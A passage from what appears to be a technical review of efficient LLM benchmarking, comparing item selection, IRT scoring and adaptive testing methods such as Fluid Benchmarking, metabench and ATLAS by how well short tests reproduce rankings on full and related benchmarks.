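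Bowyer and colleagues confirmed that regression helps, but found that choosing items carefully helps more. Their method selects items that are strongly related to the total score but only weakly related to each other. It also allows a pair of answers to count for more or less than the two answers separately. With results from 30 calibration models and 5% of the items, it predicted scores and rankings better than the alternatives on benchmarks whose answers are marked right or wrong. Anchor points also improved greatly when combined with the same kind of regression. On tests with continuous scores, such as the quality of a summary, their selection method was not consistently better than searching through random samples.

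### When new models are stronger than earlier ones

The regression's advantage disappeared when the new models were stronger than the calibration models. Its average error rose from 2.9 to 13.6 points, about three times that of plain random sampling. Increasing the number of items to 200 only reduced the regression's error to 11.1 points, while the error of plain sampling fell to 2.0. A regression fitted to weak models probably predicts scores too close to those it was fitted on. Bowyer and colleagues found a milder version of this problem, with predictions too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest, and they advise against using their subsets on models far outside the calibration range.

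A new model's similarity to the calibration models also mattered, apart from its strength. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured similarity by how often the new model succeeded and failed on the same items as the calibration models, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. The less similar the new model was, the larger the error tended to be for nearly every method except plain random sampling.

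The only method that still beat plain sampling on average was augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW, which did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. For each new model, it learns to predict success on an item from how the calibration models did on that item. It then uses these predictions to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. If *S* is the model's accuracy on *n* random items out of *N*, *T* is its average predicted score on those items and *U* is its average predicted score on the rest, the estimate is

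*S* + (1 − *n*/*N*)(*U* − *T*).

Suppose a model gets 70% on 50 items from a benchmark of 1,000, and the predictions average 72% on those items and 66% on the others. The sampled items appear to be easier than the rest, so the method subtracts the 6-point gap multiplied by 0.95, the share of items not sampled, which lowers the estimate to 64.3%. If every prediction is too high by the same amount, the error cancels. If the predictions are the same for every item, the correction is zero and the estimate is the same as with plain sampling.

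This makes AIPW safer but limits how much it can reduce the error. The variance falls by at most the square of the correlation between predicted and actual results, so a correlation of 0.5 can reduce the variance by up to 25% and the typical error by about 13%. In the experiment, AIPW reduced the error for stronger models by an average of 12.6% with 50 items and 2.3% with 200.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also conclude that no method beats plain random sampling with twice as many items. Their averages support this for stronger models, where plain sampling with 100 items had an average error of 3.1 points and the best method with 50 items had 4.0. For similar models, however, the regression with 50 items had a lower average error (2.9 points) than plain sampling with 100 (3.3 points).

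These figures measure errors in scores, and even large errors don't necessarily change a ranking. If a regression underestimates every strong model's score by 13 points, the order of those models stays the same. The experiment therefore gives serious reason to doubt predicted scores for new models, but only indirect evidence about rankings.

### Most researchers validate against the same benchmark

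Ling and colleagues surveyed 119 papers and classified 65 as methods that choose the items before the main test begins. Ten of these choose items by sampling rules or content, 26 rely mainly on earlier models' answers, and 14 shorten several benchmarks together. The other 15 first collect some easily obtained information about the model under test, such as its answers to a few shared questions, so different models can receive different items.

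The survey defines the goal of this work as keeping the difference between the short and full results below some tolerance while using fewer resources. Studies therefore usually validate a method by holding out some models, predicting their scores or order on the full benchmark, and comparing the predictions with the real results. This pattern is partly due to how the survey selected papers, because Ling and colleagues excluded new short benchmarks that didn't try to reproduce a full result. They classify removing flawed items as benchmark repair and say that a repaired benchmark needs separate validation.

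A method can be tested on unseen models, on unseen model families, on later models, or on tasks that were not used to build it. Only the last comes close to a test on another dataset.

Yauney and colleagues chose items from one half of a benchmark and compared models on the other half. When they shortened a benchmark as a whole, the short versions ranked models almost as well on the unseen half. The results were slightly worse when they shortened each subject separately. This shows that the short versions were not badly overfitted to particular items, but both halves came from the same source and had the same format and mix of topics.

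### Tests against other datasets

Gupta and colleagues compared accuracy on their filtered benchmarks with Chatbot Arena scores, which are based on human votes. Filtering raised the correlation from 0.78 to 0.85 for ARC and from 0.76 to 0.78 for MMLU, but lowered it from 0.67 to 0.66 for CommonsenseQA. Random subsets of the same size gave 0.77, 0.77 and 0.66, so filtering clearly beat random selection only on ARC.

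Even that gain is weak evidence about rankings. The filtered and full versions of ARC had a τ of 0.95, so filtering could have raised the τ with Chatbot Arena by at most about 0.05. Gupta and colleagues used Pearson correlation, which also depends on the spacing between scores. Removing easy items spread out the scores of the strongest models, which had been bunched near the top, and this alone could have raised the correlation by making the relationship with Chatbot Arena more linear.

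In their survey, Ling and colleagues describe two methods that predict results on one benchmark from results on another, which is useful when the first costs too much to run. PACE predicts scores on an expensive agent benchmark from cheap test items, and BIS estimates the score on one benchmark by reweighting existing results from another. They report that PACE can be unstable with few calibration models and that BIS does badly when the two benchmarks have little in common.

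*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct evidence on whether short versions transfer. The researchers had reward models score each language model's answers to IFEval, an instruction-following test, for helpfulness or honesty. A reward model is trained on preference judgments to predict which answers the judges would prefer. The researchers used the scores to build target rankings, which they compared with rankings from five other benchmarks.

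Among models with at least 13 billion parameters, scores on the full set of benchmarks correlated weakly with one outside ranking of helpfulness (Spearman's ρ = 0.25). The correlations for the short versions were about the same, at 0.24 for metabench's selection and 0.26 for tinyBenchmarks' selection.

### Weighting items to match a target ranking

To get closer to the target, Gutierrez and colleagues gave up the original order. Their method, BenchAlign, assigns each item a weight and scores a model by adding up the weights of the items it answers correctly. For every pair in which the target puts model *i* above model *j*, the software tries to reduce the penalty

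log(1 + exp(−(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*))),

where *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the models' scores. The penalty is 0.13 if *i* leads by 2, 0.69 if they are level and 2.13 if *i* trails by 2. Nothing in the formula stops a weight from being negative, in which case a right answer lowers a model's score.

The researchers started with 4,576 models and kept the 4,364 with results on every benchmark. They fitted the weights to smaller models and tested them on larger ones. The table gives results for unseen models with at least 70 billion parameters and shows the share of pairs ordered correctly in brackets. The second column of results uses whichever of 52 tasks correlated best with the target.

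| Target and reward model | All items, unweighted | Best single task | BenchAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, ArmoRM | ρ 0.15 (54%) | ρ 0.49 (68%) | ρ 0.71 (78%) |
| Helpfulness, GPT2 | ρ 0.04 (48%) | ρ 0.31 (62%) | ρ 0.33 (62%) |
| Honesty, ArmoRM | ρ 0.20 (56%) | ρ 0.54 (69%) | ρ 0.71 (77%) |
| Honesty, DPA | ρ 0.19 (57%) | ρ 0.49 (68%) | ρ 0.66 (75%) |

The improvement was large for three of the four targets, and the weights carried over to models much larger than those used to fit them. That transfer is encouraging because score prediction had failed on stronger models, although larger models aren't always stronger. For the GPT2 reward model, BenchAlign was no better than the best single task. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the method needs a benchmark that already correlates positively with the target.

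BenchAlign also needs a lot of data, around 1,000 models and 5,000 items. Some groups of about 20 models worked nearly as well, but the team identified them from the results and found no way to pick them in advance. Reducing the number of items was easier. On models with at least 13 billion parameters, BenchAlign reached a ρ of 0.68 with metabench's 1,500 items, compared with 0.67 with all 21,065. Without the new weights, neither set of items had exceeded 0.25, so the improvement again came almost entirely from the scoring rather than the choice of items.

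The table compares each set of weights only with the target it was fitted to, so a good match doesn't show that the ranking will hold elsewhere. The targets are also narrow, since they all come from automatic judging of answers to the same IFEval prompts. If a reward model gives higher scores to long or confident answers, the weights will rank models that write them higher. Two reward models that were both meant to judge helpfulness gave quite different results, so a target's name isn't enough to predict which ranking the weights will reproduce.

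The mathematics allows a lot of room for disagreement. If a ranking has a ρ of *c* with one target, and that target has a ρ of *r* with a second, then the ranking's ρ with the second target can lie anywhere in the range

*cr* ± √((1 − *c*²)(1 − *r*²)).

With *c* = 0.71, BenchAlign's best result in the table, and *r* = 0.5, the range is about −0.26 to 0.97. A benchmark reweighted for helpfulness could therefore predict a second, moderately related ranking almost perfectly, or order the models partly in reverse. Finding out which requires fitting the weights to one target and testing them on another.

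## What did the Fluid Benchmarking experiment show about rankings on other datasets?

Hofmann and colleagues checked their short tests against the benchmark they came from, as most researchers do, and also against a second benchmark meant to measure the same ability. They ranked a language model by its result on a short test from one benchmark, then compared this with its rank on the other. They included a condition called Random IRT, which draws items at random but scores them with item response theory. Comparing it with Fluid Benchmarking separates the effect of choosing items adaptively from the effect of the scoring.

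### Six models, tested throughout their training

The experiment tested 467 checkpoints from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers benchmark these checkpoints repeatedly to follow a model's progress, so shorter tests would help them a lot. The checkpoints came from only six training runs: 73 from Amber-6.7B, 83 from OLMo1-7B, 94 from OLMo2-7B, 61 from K2-65B, and 78 each from Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

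The six benchmarks were ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. Each had its own ability scale, fitted to the 102 calibration models, because a single scale for all six had given worse results.

Only four of the benchmarks had a partner for the validity test. ARC Challenge was paired with MMLU as tests of knowledge and reasoning, and HellaSwag with WinoGrande as tests of commonsense. Each of the four served as the short test, with its partner as the target. Ranks on the target always came from plain accuracy, which makes the results for IRT scoring more convincing because the target uses the same scoring rule as the accuracy baseline, not IRT.

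According to the paper's table captions, the averages cover six benchmarks and 2,802 values. But the breakdown by benchmark has no rank distances for GSM8K or TruthfulQA, so the validity averages must cover only four benchmarks and 1,868 values.

### Scoring helped more than selection, and both gains shrank

The table gives the average number of places between a checkpoint's rank on the short test and its rank on the other benchmark. The last two columns show how much of Fluid Benchmarking's lead over random accuracy came from IRT scoring and how much came from adaptive selection.

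| Items | Random items, accuracy | Random IRT | Fluid Benchmarking | Gain from scoring | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Item selection accounted for 40% of the improvement in rank distance on very short tests, 23% with 100 items, and about an eighth with 500. Hofmann and colleagues' conclusion that scoring raises validity and selection reduces variance is therefore too simple for very short tests.

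Fluid Benchmarking came within half a place of its best result after 50 items, and Random IRT had nearly caught up by 500. We would expect this pattern if adaptive selection only reduces noise. On average, Fluid Benchmarking neither kept a clear lead in the longer tests nor fell behind Random IRT. It should have kept its lead if adaptive selection had picked out a better measure of the shared ability, and fallen behind if the measure were worse.

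The 500-item comparison is less informative for small benchmarks. ARC Challenge has fewer than 1,200 items, so a random 500 and an adaptive 500 would share over 200 items, which makes their results more similar. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 items, they would share about 18. Separate 500-item results for each benchmark would help, but the paper breaks down its results by benchmark only at 100 items. It also doesn't report IRT scores from the full benchmarks, which would show the rank distance that remains when every item is used.

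Accuracy on the full benchmarks gave a rank distance of 9.1, the same as accuracy on 500 random items, so more items evidently couldn't bring accuracy rankings any closer to those on the other benchmark. Random IRT with 500 items reached 8.4, so with that many items, the benefit of IRT scoring seems to be less than one place. Most of the 5.9 places it gained with ten items probably also came from reducing noise. Accuracy on ten items can take only 11 values, and it counts a right answer on a poor item as much as one on a good item.

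Even a small lasting benefit from IRT scoring may not appear in other settings. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, where much of the Fluid Benchmarking team works, estimated several abilities at once from 100 models' answers to 16 benchmarks. A benchmark's average score did slightly better than this more elaborate IRT model at ranking models by their predicted performance on held-out items. This doesn't contradict the table, because the held-out items came from the same benchmarks and the IRT model was of a different kind.

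The paper's abstract says, as an example, that Fluid Benchmarking has higher validity on MMLU with fifty times fewer items. This holds for MMLU but not for the average of the four benchmarks, where the rank distance (lower is better) was 10.1 with ten adaptive items and 9.1 with 500 random items. With fifty adaptive items it was 8.8, better than with 500 random items.

### A good fixed subset came very close

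Hofmann and colleagues also compared Fluid Benchmarking with the main fixed subsets, using the same number of items in each comparison. SMART supplied a harder version of ARC Challenge, and Paech's MAGI supplied a harder version of MMLU.

| Fixed subset | Items per benchmark | Rank distance, fixed subset | Rank distance, Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor points | 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 |
| Anchor points | 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 |
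| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| metabench | 143 on average | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| SMART, ARC Challenge only | 460 | 15.9 | 14.0 |
| MAGI, MMLU only | 1,848 | 14.5 | 8.3 |

The comparison with metabench is the most relevant to adaptive selection, because metabench also picks informative items but gives every model the same ones. Its rank distance was only 0.1 places worse than Fluid Benchmarking's. Random IRT is a weak baseline because many of its items reveal little about any model. Much of the gain from selection could therefore come from avoiding poor items, which a fixed test can also do, rather than from matching items to each model.

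Fluid Benchmarking and metabench differ in more than adaptation. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), metabench's calibration used more than 5,000 model records, about fifty times as many as Fluid Benchmarking's. This may have given metabench better item values, which may have made up for its lack of adaptation. A better test of adaptation would use Fluid Benchmarking's own item values to choose one fixed set of informative items across a range of difficulties, then score it the same way Fluid Benchmarking does.

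### The gains varied widely between models

The averages hide large differences. These are the rank distances with 100 items, first for each benchmark used as the short test and then for each model:

| Short test or model | Random items, accuracy | Random IRT | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 21.9 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| MMLU | 20.5 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| HellaSwag | 12.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
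| WinoGrande | 12.4 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Amber-6.7B | 25.5 | 20.2 | 19.3 |
| K2-65B | 5.1 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| OLMo1-7B | 10.7 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| OLMo2-7B | 7.1 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 23.1 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28.1 | 15.3 | 11.6 |

Fluid Benchmarking did best in every row, but the gain from scoring came mostly from the two Pythia models, where it was 14.8 and 12.8 places. For K2-65B, the largest model, scoring made no real difference, and the whole improvement came from selection. Selection also helped OLMo2-7B more than scoring did.

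With 100 items, the gain from scoring averages 6.1 places across the six models, and the gain from selection averages 2.0. If we treat the models as a random sample, the 95% margins of error are roughly 6.6 and 1.4 places, so the gain from selection was smaller but varied less between models. These margins are uncertain because the Pythia models are closely related and the calculation ignores luck in which random items the team drew.

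ARC Challenge predicted MMLU ranks poorly even with many more items. Fluid Benchmarking's rank distance was 14.5 with 100 items and 14.0 with 460. This may be partly because weak models score little better than guessing on MMLU. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters. After 210 billion tokens (words or word pieces) of training text, the models averaged 25.9% on standard MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. If many of the checkpoints in Hofmann and colleagues' experiment also scored close to the guessing rate, their MMLU ranks depended largely on luck, and no short version of ARC could have predicted them well.

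### Ranked against which models?

A rank distance of 8.3 is hard to interpret without knowing how many models were ranked, and the paper doesn't state which models it ranked. It describes the measure only as the distance between a model's predicted and true rank.

The figures narrow down what Hofmann and colleagues could have ranked. They are too large for a ranking of just the six models, in which no model could be more than five places out. They probably don't come from ranking each checkpoint against the others from its own training run either. Two unrelated orders of 78 checkpoints differ by 26 places on average, and random accuracy put Pythia-6.9B 28.1 places out, but accuracy on 100 items is unlikely to be worse than chance. The figures also don't fit a ranking of all 467 checkpoints together, since a ten-item test with 11 possible scores could hardly place them to within 20 places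 on average.

The experiment probably measured rank distances by placing each checkpoint among the 102 calibration models. Hofmann and colleagues used the same leaderboard for their stopping rule, and the axis on their chart of rank distances runs to 50 places. Unrelated ranks among 102 models would differ by about 34 places on average. If so, the rank distance was almost 60% of that average for accuracy on ten random items, and about a quarter of it for Fluid Benchmarking with 500 items.

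If this reading is right, the experiment measured how well a short test places one new model in an existing ranking. It did not give adaptive tests to many finished models and compare their order on two datasets. That comparison would be harder in one respect, because both scores in each pair would contain measurement error. If the errors are independent and equally large, the error in the difference between two scores is about 1.4 times the error in one.

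The checkpoints also differ from the models on a normal leaderboard. They range from barely trained to fully trained, and rankings usually agree better when models vary widely in ability. They also haven't been tuned to follow instructions, and checkpoints from one run share the same design and training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well adaptive testing ranks competing finished models that different developers have prepared in their own ways. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the method could also be useful after pretraining, but they didn't test it there.

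Another weakness of rank distance is that it doesn't reflect the size of the score differences between models. Moving ten places may take a very small change in score where models are bunched together and a large one where they are spread out. So an improvement of two places doesn't correspond to any fixed improvement in how well a benchmark measures ability.

### No margins of error

The paper gives no margins of error for rank distance, but they seem likely to be substantial, at least for random accuracy. Its rank distance rose from 15.2 with 50 items to 16.9 with 100, when more items should have lowered it, so the random choice of items may change rank distance by a couple of places.

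The table may also contain a mistake. With 50 items, random accuracy and anchor points have identical results on all three of the paper's measures (15.2 for rank distance, 19.1 for variance and 0.62 for saturation). That would be a strange coincidence for two different sets of items. An error there would not affect the comparison between Random IRT and Fluid Benchmarking.

The large differences at ten items are probably real, because Fluid Benchmarking came first so consistently. The differences of 0.1 places, against Random IRT at 500 items and against metabench, are too small to favour either method. They also don't show that the methods are equivalent, since nobody knows how much the figures would change if the experiment were repeated.

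Ling and colleagues describe repeating item selection as part of validating adaptive methods. In Fluid Benchmarking, the model's answers and the item values determine the sequence of items, so repeating the selection would be useful only after recalibrating the item values on different samples of models. The software might then pick quite different items, because 102 models give only rough estimates of those values.

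### Fluid Benchmarking avoids mislabelled items

Some benchmark items have the wrong answer marked as correct. Hofmann and colleagues counted these items in 100-item MMLU tests using MMLU-Redux, for which Gema and colleagues had checked MMLU questions for such errors. On average, random tests contained 0.75 mislabelled items and adaptive tests contained 0.01.

The selection rule explains the difference. A capable model tends to give the true answer to a mislabelled item, which the grading program then marks wrong. Success on such an item is therefore weakly or even negatively related to ability, so calibration assigns it a discrimination near zero. An item with a discrimination of 0.2 gives at most 0.01 units of information, while an item with a discrimination of 2 gives at most 1. The software therefore almost never chooses mislabelled items.

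An average of 0.75 mislabelled items per random test suggests that about 53% of tests would contain at least one, if the errors are spread at random. Hofmann and colleagues' statement that nearly every random test contains one therefore seems too strong.

Avoiding these items is good, but it probably explains little of the improvement in rank distance. One mislabelled item in 100 changes a model's accuracy by at most one point, while drawing 100 items at random gives a standard error of 4 to 5 points for models with accuracies between 25% and 75%. A fixed subset that leaves out items with low discrimination would also avoid them, without an adaptive test.

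### The dispute over variance

Before the Fluid Benchmarking experiment, Madaan and colleagues had warned of a "false promise of item response theory for LLMs". They tested ten models that differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting values before training. Differences between these models' scores are therefore mostly noise to anyone comparing, say, two mixtures of training data. The scores varied much more across seeds on the 100 items that tinyBenchmarks selects than on the full benchmarks.

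The paper gives no figures for 100 random items, which would show whether the spread across seeds came from IRT or just from the length of the test, but we can estimate them. If the seeds differ only by independent random variation on each item, the spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so cutting HellaSwag from 10,042 items to 100 should multiply it by about 10. The table gives standard deviations across seeds, in percentage points.

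| Benchmark | Full benchmark | Estimate for 100 random items | tinyBenchmarks, selected items | tinyBenchmarks, combined version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.80 | 2.7 | 1.80 | 1.86 |
| GSM8K | 0.41 | 1.5 | 1.16 | 1.49 |
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 2.1 | 2.06 | 2.42 |

The estimates are somewhat high if some of the spread on the full benchmark reflects real differences between seeds. Even so, the tests' short length could explain most or all of the increase. Madaan and colleagues' warning about comparing models on 100 items still applies. They found that the short versions ranked up to 12% of pairs among 70 models in the opposite order from the full benchmark, with more reversals among the stronger models. But this is poor evidence against IRT itself, and they did not test adaptive selection.

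Hofmann and colleagues replied under the heading "The False False Promise of Item Response Theory". They measured a different kind of variance, which is how much a model's score jumps around from one checkpoint to the next. With *xₜ* as the score at checkpoint *t* and *n* as the number of checkpoints, their measure is

*n*/(*n* − 1) × Σ|*xₜ*₊₁ − *xₜ*| / |*xₙ* − *x*₁|.

The value is about 1 when a score rises steadily and higher when it goes up and down a lot along the way. With 100 items, the average was 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks, 19.8 for random accuracy, 17.8 for Random IRT and 6.1 for Fluid Benchmarking. The paper concludes that the problem came from giving every checkpoint the same items, not from IRT itself.

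Their figures support this for tests of 50 items or more, where adaptive selection accounted for most of the reduction. With ten items, IRT scoring contributed more, lowering the average from 29.0 to 18.2, and selection then lowered it to 10.7. The averages themselves are harder to interpret, because the measure divides by the net change in score and becomes very large when a model barely improves. For accuracy on 100 random items, the measure averaged 49.7 on MMLU and 3.8 on HellaSwag. For full-benchmark accuracy it averaged 23.8, worse than the 10.2 for accuracy on 500 random items, although more items should reduce noise.

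Adaptive selection also made scores follow the course of training more closely. Hofmann and colleagues calculated the absolute Spearman correlation between checkpoint order and score. With ten items, it was 0.47 for random accuracy, 0.48 for Random IRT and 0.76 for Fluid Benchmarking. This helps developers see whether a model is still improving, but the comparison is only with earlier versions of the same model on the same benchmark.

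A steadier score does not necessarily predict a model's rank on another dataset more accurately. For Amber-6.7B with 100 items, adaptive selection cut the variance measure from 16.2 to 5.5 but reduced the rank distance only from 20.2 to 19.3. On HellaSwag, switching from accuracy to IRT scoring on random items raised the variance measure from 3.8 to 12.0, while the rank distance to WinoGrande fell from 12.9 to 5.0.

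## Do later tests of adaptive selection support that result?

The evidence that adaptive selection brings a model's rank closer to its rank on a second benchmark comes from only six training runs, so it needs support from other models and data.

Five later studies are relevant to that result. Krumdick and colleagues used adaptive tests to predict a model's scores on tasks it had not attempted. Li and colleagues, who built ATLAS, mainly checked how well a short test reproduces results on the full benchmark. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, which ranks several models together, and *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which uses medical exam questions, mainly checked the same thing. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) followed one company's data-analysis agent while its developers kept changing it.

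| Study | Test-takers | What the short test had to predict | Same scoring for random and adaptive items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 models, ten at a time | Scores on tasks not attempted | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | 386 to 521 models per benchmark | Ability on the whole benchmark | Yes |
| *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* | 21 models, four at a time | Ranking on the full dataset | Apparently |
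| Medical study | 38 models, plus simulated examinees | Ability on the whole item bank | Yes, in the simulation |
| She and Lin | 287 runs of one agent | Score and ranking on the full benchmark | No |

Hofmann and colleagues measured a model's rank on a second dataset while varying only how the software chose items. None of the main comparisons in the later tests does this.

### Scores on tasks the model had not attempted

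Krumdick and colleagues first built WILD, a dataset of 65 models' answers to 109,564 items, which cover 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks. Every model answered every item under the same testing software. The models range from one with half a billion parameters to commercial systems such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the strongest are now well behind the best current models. The team left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they cost more to run and have extra settings to control.

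Krumdick and colleagues split the models at random into 55 for training and ten for testing, and repeated this 20 times. They also split the tasks. A test model answered a few items from one group of tasks, and the software predicted its accuracy on other items. They call this interpolation when the other items come from the same tasks, and extrapolation when they come from tasks the model has not attempted. In the main experiment, the software chose items from 16 tasks and predicted accuracy on 112 other tasks.

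The 55 training models had answered every item in those 112 tasks, so the software already had a difficulty and a discrimination for each item before the test models were evaluated. The experiment therefore shows how well a short test predicts a new model's results on established tasks. It is weaker evidence for how well a short test would work on a new dataset that no model has taken.

### A selection rule aimed at other tasks

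Krumdick and colleagues score each model on one general ability and two narrower ones. They add the general ability, *g*, to the earlier formula for several abilities, so that **θ** and **k** cover only the narrower ones:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*g* + **k**·**θ** − *b*))).

The general ability, *g*, is used to predict the answer to every item. During calibration, the software also predicts the answers from *g* alone, which keeps the estimates steady when a model has answered only a few items.

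The software values each item by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty in its predictions for the target tasks. Let the matrix *C* hold the current uncertainty about all the abilities, and let **k** now include the weight on the general one. Let *M* be the sum of *a*²**kk**ᵀ over the items in the target tasks. With *w* = *p*(1 − *p*) and **c** = *C***k**, an item's value is

*wa*²**c**ᵀ*M***c** / (1 + *wa*²**k**ᵀ**c**).

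Suppose there are two equally uncertain abilities, so *C* is the identity matrix. The target tasks depend ten times as much on the first ability as on the second, so *M* has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. Item A has *a* = 1 and draws only on the first ability, while item B has *a* = 2 and draws only on the second. The model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly. Item B carries four times as much Fisher information as item A, but the software picks item A because its value is 2.0 and item B's is 0.5.

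### Adaptive selection helped most in short tests

The average error on the 112 tasks was under 7 percentage points after 16 adaptively chosen items and under 6 after 128. Some of this error is unavoidable, because Krumdick and colleagues checked each prediction against a model's answers to only 128 items per task. If a model's true accuracy on a task is 50%, its measured accuracy will differ from that by about 3.5 points on average.

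The team used the same ability model to score random items, a fixed set of informative items and an adaptive test, so differences in the results come from item selection rather than scoring. Adaptive selection beat the fixed set at every budget except the largest. The paper shows the gap in charts but gives no numbers for it. Fluid Benchmarking reports a similar pattern, with the adaptive lead shrinking as tests got longer.

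The fixed set may have been a weak baseline. In the single-ability version, Krumdick and colleagues chose every fixed item to suit a model of median ability. By contrast, metabench, the fixed subset that nearly matched Fluid Benchmarking, spreads its items over the whole range of abilities. Krumdick and colleagues chose the simpler design because they had far fewer models to calibrate on.

Other fixed methods did worse than the informative fixed set. With about 64 items or more, using anchor points or spreading items evenly over the tasks worked roughly as well as random selection. The best alternative was a ridge regression fitted separately to each target task, but it did better than the informative fixed set only at 1,024 items.

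With the number of items held constant, predictions for unseen tasks tended to improve when the items came from more tasks. The extra abilities helped mainly in predicting other tasks. On unseen items from a single observed task, the one-ability and three-ability models had almost the same error after 16 items, at 5.39 and 5.46 points. In the adaptive tests drawn from 16 tasks, their errors were also similar after 16 items, but after 128 items the three-ability model had the lower error on every task. Hofmann and colleagues estimated one ability per benchmark, so longer tests in their experiment may have left useful information about the second benchmark unused.

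Krumdick and colleagues also divided each item's value by the average number of tokens that models use on it. This reduced the number of tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Picking the items that use the fewest tokens worked much worse.

### Accurate scores don't guarantee the right order

Krumdick and colleagues never rank the models by their predicted scores, even in the appendices, and an average error isn't enough to determine whether the predictions preserve the ranking. If the errors for two models were independent, normally distributed and averaged 7 points in size, the predictions would put models 5 points apart in the right order about 66% of the time, and models 10 points apart about 79% of the time.

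The errors evidently differed between models, so they could change the order in a way that an error shared by every model would not. With 16 items, the hardest model to predict was Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, which is specialised in mathematics. The three-ability model predicted it much better than the one-ability model did. For phi-4, a Microsoft model, the one-ability version was clearly better even with 128 items. Models with unusual strengths are most likely to change places between datasets, so a low average error could hide the mistakes that matter for a ranking.

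The team has released WILD, so anyone could check this. A direct test would rank the ten held-out models on each unseen task, once using random items and once using adaptively selected ones, and compare both rankings with the real order.

There is even less evidence on reasoning models. Krumdick and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 at several reasoning budgets, using items from eight tasks to predict its scores on eight others. The predictions were not significantly less accurate when the model reasoned, but a test of one model can't show whether the method would rank reasoning models correctly.

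### Rankings on related benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared rankings across datasets, but their comparison is about scoring. They ranked models on pairs of related tests, first by accuracy and then by estimated ability.

| Tests compared | Spearman's ρ, accuracy | Spearman's ρ, ability |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and MMLU elementary mathematics | 0.504 | 0.738 |
| MMLU college chemistry and MMLU high school chemistry | 0.439 | 0.904 |

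They do not indicate that adaptive selection played a part in these rankings. In the same table, they compare random halves of single benchmarks using abilities estimated without adaptive selection. The results, which come from a different collection of models, therefore support the part of Hofmann and colleagues' conclusion that concerns IRT scoring.

The gain in chemistry is surprisingly large. For ρ to rise from 0.439 to 0.904, the model rankings by accuracy and by ability must differ enough to correlate at 0.94 or less on at least one of the two tests. That is possible, since they correlated at 0.91 on ARC and 0.86 on WinoGrande. Short tests probably contribute too. College chemistry had only 77 items left after Li and colleagues removed uninformative ones, and accuracy on so few items is noisy.

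On the larger benchmarks, IRT scoring made less difference to reliability. The correlation between rankings on two random halves rose by 0.038 on WinoGrande, from 0.943 to 0.981, but by only 0.002 to 0.011 on the other four. Two pairs of tests are also limited evidence for a general claim, especially since three of the four tests are MMLU subjects and share a format.

### ATLAS against random and fixed items

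Li and colleagues tested adaptive selection by comparing each model's estimated ability with the estimate from the whole benchmark. They also estimated ability from random and fixed subsets, so the comparison with random items isolates the effect of how items are selected. The table gives the average error in ability, using the strictest stopping rule for the adaptive tests and the better of two published subsets for metabench.

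| Benchmark | 100 random items | ATLAS (items used) | metabench (items used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.167 | 0.155 (70) | 0.152 (133) |
| TruthfulQA | 0.103 | 0.064 (48) | 0.072 (136) |
| HellaSwag | 0.240 | 0.157 (41) | 0.514 (93) |
| GSM8K | 0.150 | 0.150 (70) | 0.096 (249) |
| ARC | 0.183 | 0.084 (89) | 0.134 (100) |

ATLAS had a lower error than random selection on four benchmarks and the same error on GSM8K, and it used fewer items on all five. The fixed subsets were more accurate than ATLAS on GSM8K and about as accurate on WinoGrande, but they needed many more items. metabench's large error on HellaSwag was mostly due to estimates that were too low, which does not necessarily change how the models rank.

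ATLAS's advantage over random selection was less consistent when Li and colleagues converted the ability estimates back into predicted accuracy. Random selection had the smaller error on TruthfulQA (2.1 points against 2.3), GSM8K (2.6 against 3.9) and ARC (2.9 against 3.2). ATLAS used fewer items, so these results don't make it worse overall, but they show that some of its lead depends on measuring success on the same ability scale that guides its selection.

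Li and colleagues also checked whether the item values work for an unfamiliar kind of model. They calibrated ARC without the 321 models in the Mixtral family, which have an unusual internal design, and then tested those models. The average error in ability was 0.091, slightly above the 0.084 in the table. The item values seem to work fairly well for new designs, at least on the same benchmark.

### Ranking a few models at a time

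*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* measures rankings directly. It covers summarisation, translation, open-ended questions and finding personal information in text, using scores that can take any value between 0 and 1. The researchers held out four of 21 models at a time and calibrated on the rest. They then tried to recover the four models' order on the full dataset, with a budget equivalent to about 20 items per model.

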